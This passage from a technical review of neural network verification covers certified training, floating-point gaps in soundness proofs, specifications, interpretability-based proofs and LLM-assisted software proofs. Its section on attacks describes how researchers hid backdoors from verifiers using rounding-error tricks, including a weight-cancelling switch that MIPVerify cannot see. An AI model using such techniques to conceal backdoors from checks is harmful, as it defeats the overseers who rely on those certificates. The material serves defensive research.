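### Unsound losses, sound proofs

The interval loss overestimates the worst-case loss and costs accuracy, while the loss at an input found by PGD underestimates it and leaves the network hard to verify. The most successful methods combine the two:

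- **SABR**, the method of *Certified Training*, first runs PGD and then propagates a small box around the input it finds. In the two-neuron example with v = 2 and w = −1, the worst input is x = 1. The box [1, 1.2], a tenth of the original size, gives a bound of 2·1 − 1.2 = 0.8, much closer to the true minimum of 1 than −1 was. A gradient step now raises w only 1.2 times as much as v, so the loss puts far less pressure on the cancellation.
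- **TAPS** cuts the network in two. It propagates a box through the first part and then uses PGD to search that box of hidden values for the worst outcome of the second part. The box contains values that never occur, but the search can miss the worst point, so the two errors partly offset each other. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small box.
- **MTL-IBP** adds the PGD loss and the interval loss with weights 1 − α and α. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, uses α = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but only 0.004 at 2/255.

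None of these losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst case, so a low training loss proves nothing about the network. The certificates come from a sound verifier that analyses the finished network. A badly chosen loss can reduce the number of images the verifier can certify, but it cannot make the verifier prove something false. De Palma's verifier, for example, tries interval bounds, CROWN bounds and a PGD attack, then runs branch and bound for up to ten minutes per image.

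Two methods from 2026 also use a *teacher*, a network already trained on PGD attacks that is accurate but hard to verify. CC-Dist, De Palma's method, trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's values in the last hidden layer. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), instead trains the new network so that its class probabilities on an attacked image match the teacher's on the original, and adds an interval loss with weight α. If the teacher assigns 80% to "cat" and 20% to "dog", the ideal difference between the two scores is ln 4, or about 1.4, whereas cross-entropy always rewards a larger difference.

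The weight α controls the trade-off. Melis and colleagues lowered it from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As α decreased, standard accuracy (the share of unaltered images classified correctly) rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

For the CTBENCH benchmark, Mao and colleagues systematically tuned the older methods and trained them all on the same seven-layer convolutional architecture. The table combines their results with those Melis and colleagues list for newer methods and for SortNet. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

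| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3 / not measured | 91.3 / not measured | 48.0 / not measured |
| PGD attacks | 88.7 / about 0 | 78.7 / about 0 | 46.8 / about 0 |
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.1 / 64.2 | 50.0 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 22.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
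| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

The best certified accuracy at 2/255 has risen by about five percentage points in six years, from about 60% in 2020. At 8/255, the newer methods have raised standard accuracy by several points over IBP but certified accuracy by only half a point. Chance could explain a gain that small, because when De Palma trained CC-Dist six times at this radius, the 95% confidence interval for the average was ±0.5 points.

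SortNet does better at 8/255 because its architecture prevents any output from changing by more than the largest change to any pixel. If one class's output exceeds every other by more than 2ε, the prediction is therefore certified without propagating boxes. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at large radii.

The zeros for PGD training come from ten images per network. De Palma tested 500 images on each of his PGD-trained teachers and proved 1.2% of them robust on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, none at 8/255, and 17.4% on TinyImageNet. A verifier can therefore sometimes prove robustness for a network trained only on attacks when the radius is small.

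Small differences between the newer methods mean little, because tuning affects the results as much as the method does. When Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.8%, almost five percentage points below De Palma's own result. De Palma also notes that he, like earlier researchers, tuned his methods on the images he used for the final evaluation, which makes the published figures somewhat optimistic.

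Kaulen and colleagues argue that reporting a single pair of standard and certified accuracies per method is misleading, since every method can trade one for the other. They searched automatically for the best combinations each method can reach. In this comparison, recent progress looked smaller than the original papers suggested, especially at large radii. SABR was generally better for prioritising standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP for prioritising certified accuracy.

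### What the guarantees cost

The largest drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255, AD-CERT's network misclassifies 46% of them, compared with 9% for an ordinary network of the same architecture. At 2/255, AD-CERT's network misclassifies 21%.

Part of the reason is that certified training leaves some of the network unused. An inactive ReLU returns exactly 0 and adds no width to the bounds, so interval training tends to switch neurons off. Mao and colleagues found that inactive neurons do not always reduce accuracy. On MNIST at radius 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP left more neurons inactive than IBP did and were still more accurate. But on CIFAR-10 at the large radius, none of the certified training methods kept more neurons active, although the networks needed the capacity.

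Different methods also fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues trained MNIST networks with six methods at radius 0.3, and for 452 of the 10,000 test images, no verifier run certified any of the six. If the failures were independent, there would be almost no such images. Some images seem hard to certify whatever the training method, so combining several certified networks would help less than expected from their separate error rates.

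Scale is a further limit. The largest dataset in De Palma's experiments is a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. On this dataset, CC-Dist reached a standard accuracy of 28.2% and a certified accuracy of 14.0% at 1/255, compared with 16.0% and 6.1% for the original interval training. Its PGD-trained teacher had a standard accuracy of 40.3%. Training took about four days on one graphics processor, and verification took about twelve days.

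### Coding rules for neural networks

Programmers of safety-critical software also accept restrictions that make their code easier to analyse. Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed ten such rules in 2006. They forbid recursion, require a fixed upper limit on how many times each loop can run, and prevent the program from requesting more memory once it has started.

Following these rules sacrifices little, because a flight controller can do its job without recursion. Programmers can follow them deliberately, and a tool can check the code for violations. Nobody has found a comparable rule for weights. The sign condition that makes intervals exact for two linear layers is easy to check, but it excludes most useful functions. Certified training therefore uses a penalty instead of a rule, and gradient descent determines where the network loses accuracy in exchange for tighter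 bounds.

The penalty is also tied to one property. A fixed limit on a loop helps with every later analysis of the program, whether of overflow, memory or running time, but weights trained for pixel changes of 2/255 have no such general benefit. Mao and colleagues tested certified MNIST networks on 15 kinds of image corruption and found them more accurate than an ordinary network on some kinds and less accurate on others, such as changes in brightness.

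## Real numbers in the proof, floating-point numbers in the machine

A network with high certified accuracy has thousands of robustness proofs, but most of them are about a version of the network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits, so a correct proof may not hold for the program that runs.

### One sum, two results

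The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 significant binary digits. Float64 keeps 53 and float16 keeps 11. After each operation, the processor normally rounds the exact result to the nearest number in the format. From 2^24 = 16,777,216 up to twice that number, float32 contains only even integers, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the additions:

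```
(1 + 16777216) - 16777216 = 0
1 + (16777216 - 16777216) = 1
```

A neuron adds hundreds or thousands of products. A graphics processor splits the sum among many threads and combines the partial sums in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and sometimes the timing of the run. Ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 ways, counting a + b and b + a as the same. Some libraries always add in the same order, but according to *TAO* (2025) this slows the computation and takes considerable engineering work.

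### How program analysers account for rounding

Interval analysers use *outward rounding*, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For the first sum above, an analyser working in float32 encloses 1 + 16,777,216 in [16,777,216, 16,777,218] and the final result in [0, 2]. This interval contains both the exact result, 1, and the program's result, 0. An analyser working in float64 would obtain [1, 1], which excludes the program's result. Miné (2004) therefore warns in *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors* that an interval analysis is unsound if it uses a more precise format than the program.

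Outward rounding alone is not enough for relational domains, because they cancel and rearrange terms in ways that are valid only for real numbers. Miné replaces each floating-point expression with a real one whose coefficients are intervals wide enough to cover the rounding. For example, X − 0.25·X in float32 becomes roughly [0.749..., 0.750...]·X, plus an error of at most about 2.35 × 10^−38 for results too small for full precision. An octagon analysis can then treat the expression as ordinary real arithmetic. Astrée uses these techniques, and Miné's *Weakly Relational Numerical Abstract Domains* describes them as instrumental in proving that the fly-by-wire software of the Airbus A340 and A380 has no run-time errors.

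Fluctuat, another analyser, measures how far a program's results differ from those of exact arithmetic. In *Static Analysis of Finite Precision Computations*, Goubault and Putot describe each variable by its floating-point value, its real value and the difference between them. They divide this difference among the program lines that caused it. In one example, a program computes (x − 1)^4 for x in [0, 1], first as a product and then as an expanded polynomial. Fluctuat bounds the product's error by 4.2 × 10^−7 and the polynomial's by 2.1 × 10^−6, and traces most of the polynomial's error to a single line.

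Branches can turn a tiny error into a large one. Consider

```
if x <= 2 then y := x + 2 else y := x
```

when the exact value of x is 2 but the computer has a slightly larger number. Exact arithmetic gives y = 4, while the program takes the other branch and returns about 2. Fluctuat originally assumed that both computations take the same branch. For a square-root function from industry, this led to an error bound of about 0.0005, although the two branches differ by 0.023 where they meet. The version in *Robustness Analysis of Finite Precision Implementations* adds the jump between the branches and obtains a sound bound of 0.039.

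A ReLU is harmless here because its two branches agree at 0. But the last step of a classifier, which picks the class with the highest score, is discontinuous, so an error in the last binary digit can change the answer when two scores are almost equal.

### What network verifiers assume

DeepZ and DeepPoly adopted Miné's methods and bound the rounding errors in both the network's calculations and their own. Most later verifiers do not. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and CORA among the tools that assume real arithmetic for both. PyRAT accounts for rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding outward.

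### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that refute a verifier's proofs. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that translates the problem into linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables and passes it to a commercial solver. Their method has three steps:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust.
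2. Use MIPVerify to find the allowed variant that comes closest to being misclassified.
3. Change the pixels of this variant at random by up to 0.0000002 until rounding errors push it over the boundary.

They tried 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five implementations of the same convolution, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Errors grew fastest with the Winograd algorithm, which saves multiplications but does more rounding. It accounted for 32 of the 82 successes.

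CROWN resisted this attack because its bounds are looser. It proved 29 of the original 32 MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard then built a network to make CROWN's guarantee fail. In exact arithmetic, the input to one neuron never rises above 0, so the neuron's output stays below the other class's constant score of 10^−7. CROWN proves this bound, but rounding lifts the output above 10^−7 on all five implementations.

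*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) exploits rounding inside the verifier. The central neuron of its network computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is a huge weight such as 10^17. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. MIPVerify's solvers add in a different order, lose the 1 to rounding and treat the neuron as always 0. All three solvers tested failed for every combination of parameters. They still failed almost every time when ω was spread over 20 or 50 layers to avoid a suspiciously large weight.

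Zombori and colleagues used this neuron as the switch for a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network changes its answer to the next digit. Every test image has a variant within the permitted radius of 0.1 that triggers the backdoor, so the true robust error is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence. Randomly changing every weight by about one part in a billion stops the two huge weights from cancelling. In about half of the cases the switch then stays off permanently, and in the other half the verifier can detect it. When the switch still worked, MIPVerify detected the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images. The perturbation did not change the network's accuracy. However, the defence targets only this construction, and they expect other numerical attacks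 to be possible.

In 2025, Szász and colleagues built backdoors triggered by the machine that runs the network. Murray describes them as responding to the order of summation or the precision of the arithmetic. A neuron that computes the three-number sum above could serve as such a trigger, since it outputs 0 on one machine and 1 on another. Every verifier the team tested was vulnerable.

Outward rounding does not prevent this. An analyser that evaluates the sum in the second order never rounds and obtains [1, 1]. This is a correct bound on the exact sum, but a machine that uses the first order returns 0. A sound bound for deployment has to cover every order the machine might use. By a standard result, the error in a sum of n numbers, added in any order, is at most about (n − 1)·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2^−24 for float32. For the three numbers above this is about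 4, which widens the guaranteed range to [−3, 5].

### The cost of sound bounds

Jia and Rinard argue that a safety margin, such as verifying a radius of 0.1 and promising only 0.09999, guarantees nothing unless someone proves that it exceeds the rounding error. They note that an attacker can enlarge this error by rescaling the network.

Murray's experiments support both the objection and the intuition behind the margin. Murray tested a certifier that compares the difference between two class scores with a Lipschitz constant times the radius. Other researchers had formally verified this certifier, which calculates with exact fractions, but its certificates can still be false because the network does not calculate exactly. For ordinarily trained float32 networks, Murray found counterexamples only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii, Murray searched around every certified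 test image and found none.

He then added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found a misclassified image within that radius. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced false certificates for at least 7.9% of the certified images.

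To fix this, Murray calculates a bound on the rounding error over all allowed inputs and requires the score difference to exceed that bound as well. The table gives certified accuracy with and without rounding in the network. It also shows GPUPoly, the version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, in its own float32 mode. GPUPoly had to cover a smaller set of inputs, so the relevant comparison is between the two columns for each tool.

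| Dataset | Murray, exact | Murray, float32 | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3% | 70.1% | 54.5% | 0% |

GPUPoly adds an error term to each product in its analysis, and these terms build up through the layers. Murray adds a single term to the final score difference, and here tightens that term with measurements from a float64 run of the network. CIFAR-10 loses the most because rounding errors grow with the size of the inputs, while the certified change stays small. The bound on the length of a CIFAR-10 input is 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network.

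The number of certificates also depends on the floating-point format. Both tools keep all their certificates if the network runs in float64, but can certify nothing in float16. The usual error bounds require the number of terms in a sum to be well below 1/u, which is 2,048 for float16, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs.

General software verifiers that model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit can also analyse the network's actual code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how eight such tools performed on 912 problems. Without special models of the mathematical library functions, ESBMC gave no wrong answers but solved only 162 problems. CBMC solved 371 and gave 121 wrong answers.

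### Networks without rounding errors

A designer can avoid the problem by *quantising* the network, which means restricting its weights and activations to a coarse grid. If both are multiples of 1/16, every product is a multiple of 1/256. Float32 represents all such multiples exactly up to 65,536, so every order of summation gives the same result as long as no partial sum exceeds that limit. Jia and Rinard propose a more general version, with a grid coarse enough that rounding the final sum to the nearest grid point removes any error.

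The verifier then has to model the rounding to the grid, because that rounding is now part of the network's definition. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, translates these exact operations into linear constraints with integer variables. Verification is still hard when the arithmetic is exact. The traffic-sign classifiers for which no tool in the 2026 competition produced a proof are the most extreme kind of quantised network, with weights of 1 and −1.

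Floating-point arithmetic also changes what networks can represent. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved a counterpart of interval universal approximation. For any function on floating-point inputs between −1 and 1, some network computes its rounded values exactly, and interval analysis of that network gives the exact smallest and largest value on every box. This is possible because there are only finitely many floating-point inputs. Over the real numbers, interval analysis cannot give such exact bounds even for three points on a line.

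The theorem holds even for networks without an activation function. Over the real numbers, such networks can compute only affine functions, but floating-point rounding makes them nonlinear. In float32, for instance, (x + 8,388,608) − 8,388,608 rounds any x between 0 and 1 to 0 or 1, so two additions produce a step function. But the proof assumes a fixed order of summation, and a machine that adds in another order may compute a different function. Like its counterpart over the reals, the theorem does not guarantee a network small enough to train.

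### When the verifier itself is wrong

Rounding is only one source of false proofs. The GELU transformer whose bounds left out the function's minimum was wrong even in exact arithmetic. A verifier also contains thousands of lines of code, and a single wrong sign can invalidate every later result.

One response is to check the transformers once and for all. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduced the language that Gu and colleagues later used for their generated transformers. A definition takes tens of lines instead of thousands, and an automatic procedure checks that it is sound for networks up to a chosen size. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents a successor, ProveSound, which removes the limit on the number of layers. It uses a symbolic network that represents many concrete ones, and either proves a transformer sound or finds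 the bug. The proof covers only the transformer's formula, so the program that evaluates the formula in floating-point arithmetic needs a separate argument.

*Proof production* instead checks each result. The verifier writes a certificate recording why the property holds, and a much smaller program, the checker, validates it. The earlier branch-and-bound run had to prove y ≤ 2.5, and one of its three final cases had y = 2·x1 with x1 ≤ 1. The certificate for this case only has to record that x1 ≤ 1 should be multiplied by 2, which gives y ≤ 2. The checker confirms the arithmetic in each case and checks that the cases cover all inputs. Because it does not have to search, it is fast enough even with exact fractions. A bug or rounding error in the verifier can still produce an invalid certificate, but the checker will reject it.

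Proof-producing verifiers could not previously handle tools that merge neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* divides the certificate into two parts. An existing verifier proves the property for the smaller network that merging produces, and a new kind of proof shows that this network's outputs cover those of the original. Elboher and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

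A certifier backed by a formal proof still relies on things the proof doesn't cover. Murray proved his theory in the proof assistant Rocq, while the certifier he ran is a separate Python program that he tested and audited but did not formally verify. The certifier he refuted had a complete proof, but the proof assumed real-number arithmetic and the program ran in floating point.

### Which habits carried over

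Neural network verification researchers still prove each abstract transformer sound, and can now partly automate the proofs. DeepZ and DeepPoly also adopted outward rounding and error terms, but the leading tools in verification competitions mostly don't use them. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, still describe a significant gap between soundness in theory and in practice.

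Defining the machine before proving anything about the program is the practice from abstract interpretation that has carried over least to neural network verification. Miné starts from a precise model of floating-point arithmetic and considers what compilers and rounding modes may change. Jia and Rinard likewise recommend stating which implementations a sound network verifier's results cover. Without such a statement, a software update that changes the order of summation can invalidate a certificate even though the weights stay the same.

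## What there is to prove: specifications, meaningful variables and large language models

Even a certificate that accounts for rounding covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Program analysts often did not have to write one. Urban and Miné point out that the properties Astrée proves come with the programming language. The C standard determines what counts as an error, such as an invalid pointer or an access outside an array. Program analysts could also rely on variables that had a meaning. People who verify networks usually have neither a ready-made specification nor meaningful variables.

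### Properties that need no author

Proving the built-in properties establishes little about a neural network. A feed-forward ReLU network has no pointers or divisions, and its arrays have fixed sizes, so almost no run-time errors are possible except overflow to infinity. A network that never crashes can still label every stop sign as a speed limit, so its developers have to write the precondition and postcondition themselves.

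Checking built-in properties also misses many errors in ordinary software. A *logic bug* breaks a rule that the developers intended but never stated, for example that users can read only their own messages. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds (2025) argues that a precise specification is possible only for a small and unusual group of systems, such as compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and the cores of operating systems. Each has a clear boundary, simple mathematics and users who agree on what it should do. Dodds thinks that verifying such a system is "not difficult, merely expensive", but he doubts that anyone could write a coherent specification for a web browser. An image classifier is more like the browser,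 since nobody can define a picture of a cat by a formula over pixel values.

### Inputs with physical meaning

Some networks do belong to Dodds's small group. The ACAS Xu networks for collision avoidance have five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. Each network computes a score for five possible instructions, and the lowest score wins. One instruction is "clear of conflict", and the others are weak or strong turns to the left or right. Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in their 2017 paper on Reluplex. The third one is

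- φ: the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards us, with speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second;
- ψ: "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

At the same altitude, these aircraft would collide in less than a second. The property does not refer to any test example, and a pilot could read it and object to it. It is still only a small part of a specification, because it does not specify which turn is correct or cover aircraft that approach from the side.

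Urban, in *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, considers networks that replace a slower calculation of how much runway an aircraft needs. The six inputs are weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope. In a toy example with four hidden layers of three neurons, each input ranges over [−1, 1] after rescaling, and the outputs compare the estimated distance D with a runway length of 2,500:

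```
landing   := 2500 - D
go_around := D - 2500
```

The property is that "landing" scores higher for every input in the range, which means D < 2500. Interval analysis bounds the difference between the two scores by [−6171, 5000] and raises an alarm.

The alarm is false. D is the sum of two terms that are never negative. Interval analysis bounds the first by 2,401 and the second by 3,185, and allows for both reaching their maximum at the same time. This can't happen with these weights, because the second term is zero wherever the first is large, so D never exceeds 2,401.

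Because the inputs have a meaning, an engineer can also write a property that compares two runs. For example, a faster aircraft should not need less runway if nothing else changes. In the toy network, raising the speed from −0.6 to −0.4 with the other five inputs at −1 lowers D from 84 to 65. The network satisfies the first property everywhere but fails this equally reasonable one, and nobody would look for the failure without first thinking of the property. Computer scientists call such properties of several runs *hypersafety* properties.

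A network that replaces an existing calculation has a further advantage, because the old calculation can serve as a nearly complete specification if the engineer requires the network to stay within some tolerance of it.

### A ball in place of "similar input"

Singh and colleagues distinguish such *global* properties from *local* ones, which concern the neighbourhood of one test input. They note that global properties are hard to formulate for images and text, because a single pixel or vector component has no clear meaning. Local robustness avoids this problem by using a ball around the test input to approximate the set of similar inputs.

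There are good reasons to doubt that this is strong evidence of safety. A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust. The ball also leaves out most of the changes that matter. If a picture with a sharp edge between black and white moves by one pixel, some pixel values change by 1, which is about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255. The test images are also only a sample, and a new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all the balls around them. The balls of radius 8/255 around all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images fill less than 10^−3,690 of the space of possible images, although this figure exaggerates the problem because most of that space is noise that no camera would produce.

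Text fits the idea even less well. "The film was good" and "the film was not good" differ by one word but need different labels. A verifier can instead put a small ball around the vectors that represent the words, but almost none of the points in it correspond to a word.

Local robustness is defended as a necessary condition that one can test. If two images look identical to a person but the network gives them different labels, at least one label must be wrong, and we know this without defining the classes. A counterexample therefore reveals a real error, provided the ball is small enough that the correct label is the same throughout. Singh and colleagues accept that local properties are not ideal, but point out that each proof covers infinitely many unseen inputs, which no ordinary test can do. A developer can also require a minimum share of successful proofs before releasing a network.

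The defence justifies using local robustness to find faults, but not treating high certified accuracy as evidence of safety, because a network can meet a necessary condition and still fail in other ways. Some certified networks, for example, misclassify almost half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

### Which neurons a proof needs

A proof of robustness might at least indicate whether the network relies on sensible features, but it is hard to read because it consists of shapes in hundreds of dimensions. ProFIt, which Singh and colleagues describe as the first method for interpreting such proofs, reduces the proof to a few neurons. It projects the shape at a layer onto each neuron, which gives one interval per neuron, called a *proof feature*. It then ranks these features by their importance to the proof and keeps only enough of them to preserve the property.

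Suppose the last layer computes the difference between the two best class scores as

```
d := 2*h1 + h2 - h3
```

with h1 in [1, 2], h2 in [0, 0.4] and h3 in [0, 0.5]. The lower bound on d is 2 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the network is robust. One can rank the neurons by how much each could contribute to d, which is at most 4 for h1, 0.5 for h3 and 0.4 for h2. If we keep only h1 and set the other two to zero, the lower bound is 2, and the property still holds. Without h1, the lower bound is −0.5. The proof therefore rests on h1, and an analyst can study which parts of the image affect that one neuron. The shortened calculation is a summary of the proof and does not replace it, because the real network still includes h3, which counts against the property.

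Singh and colleagues compared the proofs for networks from different kinds of training:

| Training | What the most important proof features depend on |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | spurious parts of the image that do not match human intuition |
| On attacks | fewer spurious parts |
| Certified | no spurious parts, but some meaningful ones are missing too |
| Attacks and certified training combined | meaningful parts, with spurious ones selectively removed |

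So a correct proof can rest on features that a person would consider irrelevant to the class. Singh and colleagues conclude that a network can satisfy a safety property and still be untrustworthy. However, a person has to judge which features are spurious, and that judgement is not proved.

### Variables from interpretability

ProFIt starts from a finished proof and looks for meaning in it. The opposite approach is to first find out how the network works, then use that knowledge to construct a proof. Astrée's developers dealt with digital filters this way. Once they recognised a filter, they knew which ellipse to look for.

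In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried this on small transformers that output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64^4 ≈ 16.8 million inputs, so a computer can measure the accuracy exactly by running them all. A shorter proof has to use how the transformer works. The attention layer gives most of its weight to the largest number, and the rest of the network copies that number to the output. A proof based on these two steps can use small combinations of numbers instead of whole sequences.

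Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful explanation gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the part of the weights the explanation left out. A proof must assume the worst about this part at every step, and the errors add up. For example, if 4,000 unexplained neurons can each change a score by 0.01, the proof has to allow for a change of 40.

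Two papers from 2026 combine interpretability with bound propagation on more typical transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* aims to guarantee that an edit to a network removes one skill and preserves others for all inputs in a ball. For a small ReLU network, CROWN's certified radius matched an exact solver's. No exact solver can handle softmax and layer normalisation, so for a transformer the paper compares each certified radius with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeds, and the true radius lies between the two.

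*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether a claim about an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, holds for every input in a neighbourhood. In one experiment on BERT-tiny, a language model with two layers, the bounds over a ball of radius 0.002 were too loose to tell two heads apart. The bounds over a shape fitted to five paraphrased sentences could distinguish them. The improvement came from choosing a more meaningful set of inputs, although the shape does not cover every way to express the same thought.

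Two leading interpretability teams no longer make fully explaining large models their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of more immediate problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding a network's mechanisms, and now prefers work that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are that researchers have to investigate misaligned behaviour, and that they may become less able to catch problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning.

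In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image classifier were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture.

Even if Cammarata is right, a label for each neuron would not be enough for an abstract domain. A programmer who knows that i is an index into an array of length n can write down 0 ≤ i < n, and an analyser can check it. The label "wheel" describes which images usually raise a neuron's value, but it implies no inequality that holds for every image. Labels could still help to decide which neurons to analyse together, as Astrée used the blocks of a C program to group variables into packs.

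### How large a model can be

The models in these experiments are tiny. BERT-tiny has about 4.4 million parameters, and the vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition had at most 76,000. A language model with a trillion parameters is more than 200,000 times as large as BERT-tiny and at least 13 million times as large as those vision transformers.

Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, ran CROWN on a network with 4,096 input values, a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and one output. Its roughly one billion weights fill 4 gigabytes. Bounding the output for a batch of 2,048 inputs, each perturbed by up to 0.01, took 27 gigabytes. In the same format, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take up 4,000 gigabytes, enough to fill 84 graphics processors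 of the kind they used, before any bounds are computed.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways to divide the work between two processors. The first splits both the weights and the bound calculations, which halved the memory each processor needed. To avoid constant communication, it uses interval bounds for some hidden neurons, which loosened the final bounds by up to 792 on a six-layer MNIST network. The second method splits only the stored weights and reassembles each layer's matrix just before using it. It reduced peak memory by only 34% to 39% on wide networks, but the bounds were identical to those from one processor.

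More processors can therefore solve the memory problem, but they don't reduce the looseness that builds up with depth. The billion-weight network did not have this second problem because it had only one hidden layer.

### Bounds on the probability of an output

For one fixed prompt, it is possible to prove something about a full-size language model without bounding its layers. The quantity to bound is the probability that the generated text meets a constraint. Suppose the model must never reveal a certain password, which for simplicity is a single token. Once a text contains the password, no continuation can repair it. The verifier runs the model and reads off the probabilities of the next token:

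1. The first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.6, "The" with 0.3 and the password with 0.1. The chance of a safe text is therefore at most 0.9.
2. After "Sorry", the text ends with probability 0.5, the password follows with 0.2, and other tokens follow with 0.3. This adds 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.3 to the proven safe texts and 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.12 to the unsafe ones.

The probability of a safe text now lies between 0.3 and 1 − 0.1 − 0.12 = 0.78. Each further step can only tighten these bounds. BEAVER, a tool that Tarun Suresh and colleagues presented in December 2025, automates this kind of search.

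The size of the model affects only the time per step, since the verifier uses the model's exact probabilities without relaxation. The length of the text matters much more. If the most likely token always has a probability of 0.9, the most likely text of 100 tokens has a probability of only 0.003%, so the verifier may have to examine a very large number of texts. The result also holds for only one prompt, and a guarantee for a large set of prompts would again require bounds over many inputs at once.

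### Proofs for 123 libraries

Language models have meanwhile made proofs about ordinary software much less laborious. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude and the verification company Theorem proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Gross and Agrawal, who had worked on the proofs about small transformers, also took part. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and the work took a few weeks.

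The properties came from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program many automatically generated inputs and report any crash. Each test therefore already contains a specification that the program should exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The project turned 239 such tests into statements about every input of less than 64 megabytes, which is more than 10^150,000,000 inputs. Claude wrote the proofs, and the small core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

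EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of the no-crash guarantee. The guarantee applies to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. It covers only the parts of each library that the tests reach, and it does not rule out other kinds of bugs.

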